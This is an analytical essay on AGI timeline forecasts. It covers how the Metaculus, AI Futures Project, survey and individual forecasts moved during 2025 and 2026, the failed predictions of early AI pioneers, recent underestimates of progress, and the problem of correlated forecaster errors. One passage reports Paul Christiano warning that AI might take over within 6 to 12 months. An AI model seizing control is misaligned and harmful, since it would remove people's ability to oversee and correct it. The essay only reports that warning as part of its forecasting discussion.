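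Metaculus and the institute both count only publicly known systems, so an AGI that a company kept secret would not count. Both also let forecasters allow for laws and pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These differences explain part of the gap between the forecasts, but they probably don't account for twenty years of it.

The most recent large survey of AI researchers dates from December 2024, but its best-known result is about mathematics. For AGI, people still mostly cite the 2023 survey, which gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that earlier surveys had a similar gap between the two dates, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164.

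Combining the answers takes judgement too. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Suppose half the respondents give a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and the other half give 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040, although no respondent gave that answer.

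Researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. In 2026, after more than a decade of rapid progress, the institute's experts gave about the same date. The definitions and respondents differ, so the comparison is loose. The earlier group may have foreseen roughly how fast the field would move, or people asked about a distant event may tend to name a date a few decades away.

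### Dates that moved out and back

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, which many readers missed. Over the following months they pushed their forecasts later. The model they published that December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they now expected AI to help less with research before that point. Within a year, they had changed their minds again because METR reported that AI was giving Anthropic a great deal of help.

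The table shows how their medians for the Automated Coder moved during 2026, alongside Metaculus's date for general AI.

| Forecast | January or February | April | Summer or autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Metaculus, general AI | April 2033 | Not available | November 2030 |

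By November, the group expected a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. Kokotajlo's 2034 date is from January, and he has revised his forecasts three times since, though some articles from October 2026 still gave 2034 as his current date.

The AI Futures Project attributed its April change mostly to new measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

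Metaculus forecasts also moved later and then earlier again. At the start of 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 shows April 2033. The median then moved back to November 2030, seven months later than the early-2025 median. Anyone who treated the three-year delay as a trend would have been misled, and treating this year's move to earlier dates as a trend could be a similar mistake.

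Wiblin spent the start of 2026 explaining why people's timelines were getting longer, and later called what he published perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever put out. In July he reviewed the year's evidence again. He counted five reasons to expect AGI sooner, including useful agents and revenue growth, and one reason to expect it later, which was that AI still performed poorly at messy real-world work. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year. He said he would be shocked if AI fully automated AI research in 2026, but he could imagine it happening in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028.

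Wiblin still saw "a very real chance" of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. He thinks four unanswered questions separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. The first two are how many of a researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and whether current training misses something essential. The other two are how much practice on checkable tasks helps with other work, and how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research.

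METR's November report on Anthropic led forecasters to revise their estimates again. Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that the lack of continual learning would delay AGI, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had written in March that waits of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In November he warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks some people are now overreacting, and that many of them are only making changes they should have made months earlier.

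People who did not change their forecasts often think the new evidence does not affect what their forecast depends on. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly, and better test scores do not make organisations such as hospitals change faster. Wiblin changed his forecast very little after AI's first big mathematical result because he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. Ege Erdil has changed his forecast, but his median for full automation is still as late as 2040.

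The panel's forecasts as a whole changed only slightly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Predictions that came too early

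The founders of AI were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

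Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after Simon predicted it would take a computer ten. If his prediction about all human work also took four times as long as he expected, it would come true in 2045. One ratio isn't enough to base a forecast on, but the chess example shows that a prediction can be decades too early and still be right about what is possible.

Simon and Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they had no good way of telling how much harder everything else would be. Forecasters now have years of measurements, but recent predictions have also failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. It counted the other four as misses: Geoffrey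 Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

This test is harsh because the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and scores a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. By mid-2026, for example, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. That was still below Amodei's figure, but it makes his mistake much smaller than Hinton's.

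The American public was optimistic too. In a survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019, respondents gave even odds that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person by 2026. Those with degrees in computer science or engineering expected it to take somewhat longer. In the institute's 2026 poll, however, the public gave the latest forecast of any group, a median of 2037 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks.

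### Predictions that came too late

Since the beginning of 2025, most errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd assessed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. A smooth S-shaped curve between his two predictions would have reached that score in spring 2030.

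He also underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He predicted a score of 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

AI's progress on famous mathematics problems surprised forecasters even more. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. At a constant annual rate over 15 years, that implies a chance of about 6% in the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems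 in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Forecasters had made a similar mistake earlier, despite long discussion. In a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar describes, 169 forecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other. By the end, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

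Leaders of AI companies did better than most in Todd's scoring, though what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also did well, although it predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

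Todd explains why his early predictions were too low. In March 2025, the faster progress that began with reasoning models was only about six months old, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model's score is low, going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so scores can barely move for a while and then rise quickly.

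Forecasting a pace between two trends was reasonable at the time. If progress had returned to its old speed, the same forecasts would now look too optimistic. The misses on FrontierMath, programming and revenue also share a cause, so they are closer to one mistake than several. They are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated one period of fast progress, but weaker evidence that forecasters are always too cautious.

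### Speed and distance

Forecasters know what a perfect test score is, but nobody knows how much more progress AGI requires, so learning that progress is faster or slower than expected isn't enough to work out a new date. Suppose someone in early 2025 thought AGI was ten years away at the speed they expected, and progress has since been twice as fast. At that pace, AGI should arrive in 2030 instead of 2035 if they were right about how much progress was needed. If AGI actually requires twice as much progress as they thought, it should still arrive in 2035.

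Simon and Minsky mainly misjudged how much AGI would require, whereas the forecasters of 2025 mainly misjudged how fast AI would improve. Todd's scoring is therefore a good reason to distrust a late forecast that assumes slow progress on tests. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a late forecast based on the view that AI will ace every test and still lack something AGI needs.

Companies also train for skills that tests measure and customers pay for, so those skills could improve faster than others. Revenue can grow very quickly if one product, such as a coding agent, is good enough. The forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics were not too cautious about everything. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies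 was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though in October the outcome still looked likely to fall within his range.

In one case, though, success on a test did carry over to something harder. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new results, but AI took less than a year to get from one to the other. Nobody can yet say whether success on well-defined office tasks will carry over to running an office.

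### How many independent opinions?

Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors only if people make different ones. If there are *n* forecasters and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 339 experts, the number in Murphy and colleagues' panel, and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. Nobody has measured the real correlation for AGI, but it is unlikely to be small, because most forecasters look at the same METR charts and the same few companies' announcements. One report on Anthropic was enough to change the dates of several prominent people within two weeks.

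Forecasters also rely on each other's judgment. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated how quickly the speedup from AI coding help was growing. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that it was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland weaker evidence than it appears.

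A range of medians also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. In August, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for the Automated Coder were just over two years apart, while Lifland's own 10% and 90% dates were 43 years apart.

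Public debate probably sounds more certain of an early date than the field as a whole is, because of who chooses to take part. Someone who thinks AGI is imminent has a strong reason to study it, join an AI company or write about it, while someone who expects it in fifty years will usually work on something else. People also announce a changed forecast more often than an unchanged one, so a list of people who changed their forecasts in November doesn't show how many didn't. A standing panel reduces this problem because its members have to answer whether or not they have changed their minds. Surveys of published researchers do too, but many respondents may have given AGI little or no thought beforehand.
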